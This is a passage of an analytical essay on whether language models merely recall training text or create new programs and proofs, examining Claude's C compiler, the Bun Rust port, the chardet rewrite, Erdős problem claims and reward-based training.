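Changing a calculation halfway through is a harder test for the lookup explanation. Wu and colleagues gave Llama models sums such as "4=1+3", stopped after the plus sign, and pushed their internal state from "three" towards "two". With a strong enough push, the models wrote 2 and then added "+1", giving "4=1+2+1", in over 90% of cases. A model reciting a stored sum would have left the sum wrong. However, the numbers were small, and the corrected sums may well appear in the training text.

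One finding by Lindsey and colleagues fits the search claim better. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for Texas and then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento". The model seems to have looked up two facts and joined them. The researchers also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, as one would expect if the model had memorised the combination too.

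If a model looked up answers in a single index of meanings that every language could search equally well, it should give the same answer in every language. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Bridging the Language Gap*, start from the observation that a model can answer this kind of two-step question in English and fail on the same question in another language. They ask whether the model lacks the facts or has them but can't retrieve them. Either way, the failure is evidence against such an index. It is equally strong evidence against a single reasoning process that ignores language, so both sides have to allow for some knowledge that stays tied to the language in which the model learned it.

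A better experiment would transplant a concept that no dictionary contains. Researchers could describe an imaginary tool with a made-up name in a Spanish prompt, then move the model's state for that name into a Chinese prompt for a definition. If the model could explain the tool in Chinese, the explanation could not have come from a stored entry. The planning experiments by Kharlapenko and colleagues come closest, because only the prompt gave their disguised actions meaning, but they transplanted states within a single language.

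## Do models write programs and proofs that no source contains?

The experiments on models' internals mostly used words that any dictionary defines. Programs and proofs are a harder test for the search claim. They can run to thousands of lines, a computer can often check whether they work, and people can look for earlier versions. The source code of most common kinds of software is public, so critics argue that a model that seems to write a new program may be translating an old one into another programming language.

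### A compiler written by sixteen copies of Claude

A compiler turns a program that people can read into instructions for a processor. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, wrote a compiler for the language C. Carlini works at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000.

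Language models wrote a C compiler in about 100,000 lines of Rust, a much newer language than C. It can build the core of the Linux operating system for three kinds of processor, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game *Doom*. The compiler passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

Claude had no internet access, so it could not fetch another compiler's source code, but it could run GCC, a long-established C compiler. When Linux failed to work, a program compiled most of its files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If Linux then worked, the fault was not in the files Claude's compiler had handled. Claude could therefore compare its results with correct ones without seeing how GCC produced them.

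Claude's compiler has serious limits. The programs it produces are less efficient than those GCC produces with all optimisations switched off. One piece of Linux's start-up code for x86 processors has to fit into 32 kilobytes, but Claude's compiler produced a version of over 60, so GCC compiles that piece instead. Carlini tried hard to fix such problems, but new features and repairs frequently broke things that had worked.

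Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large project. These models had presumably trained on GCC's source code, which has been public for decades. Having that code available was evidently not enough to write a good compiler, though a better model may also recall more of it.

### Did Claude translate an existing compiler?

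In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) gives the same explanation as the critics, that Claude "effectively translated large swaths" of LLVM and GCC into Rust. He has some authority on this because he started LLVM, which, like GCC, is a leading open-source compiler project. His evidence is mainly the compiler's design. Compilers convert a program into an intermediate form before producing instructions, and Claude's version of that form has parts that LLVM developers know by name, such as GetElementPtr and Mem2Reg. Lattner sees nothing novel in the compiler and compares it to the work of a strong undergraduate team. He calls it ridiculous to criticise Claude's compiler for learning from earlier ones, since he learned from GCC himself when he built Clang, LLVM's C compiler. But he also mentions reports that Claude reproduced standard files closely resembling existing ones, and says the compiler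 raises uncomfortable questions about intellectual property.

The names show that Claude had learned about LLVM, but not that it converted LLVM's code piece by piece, as the search claim implies. In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, Derek Jones, who has written several industrial compilers, says he also suspected regurgitation at first. He searched for a selection of the comments in Claude's code and found no matches, which is weak evidence against translation because a translator could reword the comments too.

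One reply to Lattner is that anyone moving LLVM to Rust would have to rethink one of its central data structures. LLVM's C++ code links each instruction to the instructions whose results it uses, and links those back to it. Rust gives each piece of data a single owner and restricts how other parts of the program may refer to it. Ordinary Rust references do not allow such two-way links, so Rust programmers often number the instructions and store the numbers instead.

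The compiler's mistakes are more informative than its design. Jones found that it fails to reject many invalid programs. For example, it accepts conflicting declarations of the same name and arithmetic on a "struct", a bundle of values that C does not allow programs to add. Jones is not surprised, because the training data is source code that compiles, which contains none of the errors a compiler has to flag.

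If he is right, Claude learned C largely from working programs. But its training text very probably included the source code of GCC and Clang, which contains checks for exactly these errors. If Claude had translated those parts of either compiler, its own compiler should have included the checks. Another possible reason the checks are missing is that Carlini's targets did not require them, since Linux, PostgreSQL and *Doom* are all valid programs.

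Regehr (2026) tested the compiler with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from his research group that generate random C programs. Someone else had already found that it miscompiled 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr asked OpenAI's Codex to fix each fault he found. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 new programs from each tool exposed no further errors. The compiler therefore turned out to be fairly close to generalising beyond its test suite for the part of C that these tools cover, although another model had to make the repairs. Lattner had concluded that it would not generalise well.

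The faults were also unlike GCC's. One concerned unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative in C. Negating an unsigned 8 in 32 bits should wrap round to

$$2^{32} - 8 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}288,$$

but Claude's compiler could treat the result as an ordinary −8. Regehr compares the 11 faults to the mistakes of someone who writes a C compiler without reading the language standard carefully. He doesn't think his group ever found one like them in GCC.

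A translation of GCC would have kept GCC's correct handling of such numbers. Claude more likely rebuilt these parts from general knowledge of compilers and got details wrong. Lattner is probably right about where the design came from, but much of the code does not seem to be translated.

### What a real translation looks like

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its creator works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig to Rust. Up to 64 copies of a pre-release Claude Fable 5 did this in 11 days for around $165,000.

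This time Claude had the original source code to work from. Sumner first wanted a transliteration, Rust that looked as if a program had converted the Zig automatically, and left translation into more idiomatic Rust for later. The Rust version passed Bun's entire test suite, which makes over a million checks on each of the three main operating systems.

Even this port took more than replacing each Zig symbol with a Rust one. In Zig, programmers decide when to free memory, while Rust code must make clear which part of the program owns the data and for how long. The Zig code often didn't specify this, so Claude had to trace how the program used each field of each data structure. When Claude first tried to compile the result in separate parts, it got about 16,000 errors and had to work through them.

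Bun nevertheless kept its architecture. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its rules. This weakens the ownership argument against Lattner, because a program can evidently move to Rust without a new overall design.

Sumner reports that the port introduced 19 known faults, most of them in code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Such code resembles false friends in human languages, like the English "gift" and the German *Gift*, which means poison. In Zig, Bun's "assert" always runs the instruction inside it, but Rust's "debug_assert!" drops that instruction from the version that users receive. One such instruction added a file to a list, so the released program never added the file.

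The Rust port also repeated a mistake from the Zig code, where a position in a list was off by one. Scholars use shared errors like this to work out which manuscript a scribe copied. The same method could help check whether Claude's C compiler was copied, though its known faults don't seem to come from GCC. A systematic search for old GCC and LLVM bugs in Claude's code would be a better test than comparing the names of components.

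The Bun example shows that a model can translate a very large program when it has the source, but not what the model would write without the source.

### Rewriting a program from memory

The rewrite of chardet comes closer to that. Chardet is a Python library that guesses a text's character encoding. Its licence, the LGPL, requires modified versions to keep the same terms, and its maintainer, Dan Blanchard, wanted to drop that condition. He started with an empty folder, gave Claude a list of requirements, and told it not to look at the old code. Claude wrote the new version in five days. Blanchard released it in March 2026, and according to its release notes, it is 41 times faster than the previous version.

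The old code was almost certainly in Claude's training text. Blanchard tested Claude's recall by asking it to describe the old program without looking anything up. The description got the overall architecture and many details right, but it left out several components and got one formula wrong. The old code names three stages of a calculation and identifies the others only by number, but Claude invented the names ME_ONE, ME_TWO and ME_THREE for some of the numbered stages.

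This is much like Chiang's blurry copy, and a program that relied on it for details would have had errors wherever the memory was wrong. But Claude did not need to remember the old code exactly, because the new program works differently. The old program ran dozens of detectors in parallel and picked the result with the highest confidence, while the new one passes the text through 12 steps, each of which settles the answer or narrows the possibilities.

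Blanchard also compared the two versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores formatting and variable names. The average similarity was 0.04%, and the highest was 1.30%. The three matches were import statements, the setup of command-line options, and two unrelated lists.

The experiment was not clean, because some copies of Claude read old files during the project, in some cases at Blanchard's request. The most serious case involved a 567-line file that included parts of the old architecture. According to the transcripts, Claude read this file two days after finishing the new detection engine, so it can't explain the engine's design.

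Low similarity would not prove that the new code is independent of the original. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that a translation of chardet into Lisp would also score very low, yet most people would say it derived from the original. The new code's different architecture is better evidence of independence, because a translation would normally keep the original's architecture, as Bun's did.

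The architecture may still have come from other programs. Blanchard says that version 7 uses the same broad techniques as detectors from Google, IBM and Mozilla, and he thinks these techniques are natural solutions to the problem. Claude had probably trained on some of those detectors too. The new chardet could be a recombination of methods from several programs, even though it is not a translation of the old one.

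The legal argument about chardet doesn't help much here, because copyright protects expression, and expression is what a model changes under the search claim. Richard Fontana, a co-author of the LGPL's third version, said in a comment quoted by Willison (2026) that he knew of nobody who had identified surviving copyrightable expression in version 7. But a program could be legally independent and still take all of its content from a source.

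The material a model works from seems to affect the design of the program it writes. Armin Ronacher reports in *AI And The Ship of Theseus* that a model ported one of his libraries to another language by working from its tests, and chose a different design. In *My answers to the questions I posed about porting open source code* (2026), Willison describes a model that worked from an existing Python library to port it to JavaScript. He kept the original licence and treated the result as a derivative work.

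A stronger test would ask a model to write a compiler from a newly invented programming language to a newly invented processor, with both described only in the prompt. If the model succeeded, it could not have copied the code from an existing compiler, though it could still have taken the methods from one.

### Has anyone proved it before?

Novelty is easier to define in mathematics, where a theorem either has a published proof or does not, but a published proof can be hard to find. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, objected that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted his post.

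The episode was clearly useful retrieval, but GPT-5 was searching the published literature rather than its own training text. The episode also shows how easily people can mistake retrieval for discovery. If a model had recalled one of those solutions from its weights and written it in different notation, even a specialist might have thought it was new.

In September 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI reported results on FrontierMath Erdős, a set of 68 open problems. A run with a fixed budget solved two of them, or about 3%. That rate is low, but the results include the failures, which announcements of new proofs usually leave out. A model that could only find and re-express existing solutions should solve no open problems, so the two successes count against the search claim unless someone finds earlier proofs.

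On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published a far larger collection, 722 manuscripts by a model it has not released, with the announcement *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to *The Next Web*, they include a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Neither result would settle the Riemann hypothesis or the full Hodge conjecture, which are both famous open problems.

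Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every logical step. OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors. As of 7 October, mathematicians have had only a day to examine the collection, so it is too early to treat all 722 as established, let alone as new.

A proof that passes Lean's check still needs a human reader. The check confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not mean what its title suggests. For example, Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so $2 - 3$ equals 0 there. Someone who overlooks this can write a formal statement that is much easier to prove than the intended one. Lean also does not check whether an old paper already contains the result.

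A search of old papers can also miss a source. On 23 September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's statement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, the model may have received an important part of the discovery from its users, and a search of published work would not have revealed this.

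Both accounts can be true, since Anthropic said only that Claude helped. To judge what Claude added, biologists would need to compare the group's findings with the final result and see what the model received. The same applies in mathematics, where a user may supply the decisive idea in a prompt.

### Training without a text to imitate

Unlike pretraining, training by reward needs no existing document, only a problem $x$ and a way to check the answer, such as a test suite or Lean. If the reward $R(y)$ is 1 when the model's attempt $y$ passes the check and 0 when it fails, developers adjust the weights $\theta$ to increase the expected reward:

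$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(y),$$

where $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$. The formula contains no human solution, and any attempt that passes the check earns the reward, even if nobody has written anything like it before.

Suppose a proof needs ten steps, and the model chooses each step correctly one time in five. It will complete the proof about once in ten million attempts, since $0.2^{10} \approx 10^{-7}$, so rewarding it for this proof alone would be nearly useless. But it will complete a two-step proof once in 25 attempts, which is often enough to learn from. If practice on short proofs raises its accuracy to 90% per step, and the improvement carries over to longer ones, it will complete the ten-step proof about 35% of the time, even if no document contains that proof.

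The model still needs some initial ability, which language models get mostly from human text. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found some support for the sceptics' reply that training by reward only brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The models trained by reward solved more problems than the original models when each had one attempt per problem, but the original models solved more when given many attempts.

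This suggests that reward mostly made existing abilities more reliable, at least in those models. It does not show that the original models had stored the solutions. In the example above, even the untrained model would occasionally choose all ten steps correctly and so write a proof it had never seen.

Reward and testing both involve searching through candidate solutions rather than stored text. Over nearly 2,000 sessions, Carlini's agents wrote code, ran the tests and tried again, without any change to their weights. This search probably explains much of the compiler's success.

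### New results from old methods

A new proof may use no new method. For example, one paper might prove that every A is a B, and another that every B is a C. If nobody has connected the two papers, "every A is a C" is a new theorem, and a model can prove it by joining the two known results.

This is recombination, the kind of novelty easiest to reconcile with the claim that models only search and copy. The model still has to work out that the two results can be combined, which neither paper states. This may be easy with only two results, but a longer proof can require dozens in the right order, often adapted to conditions that their authors did not consider.

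Human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from known methods, so finding known methods in a model's proof doesn't show that the model copied it. If a model correctly proves a previously unproved theorem, anyone who says it only searched and copied has to count the choice and arrangement of those methods as a mere change of expression. That is hard to defend, because the arrangement is usually what earlier mathematicians had failed to find.

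Lattner distinguishes implementing known abstractions from inventing new ones, and points out that an idea that does not exist yet has no test suite. Similarly, Lean can confirm that a proof is correct but not that a new definition is worth having. Training by reward therefore works best on problems that people already know how to state. Mathematicians usually judge a new concept by what others do with it, which can take years.
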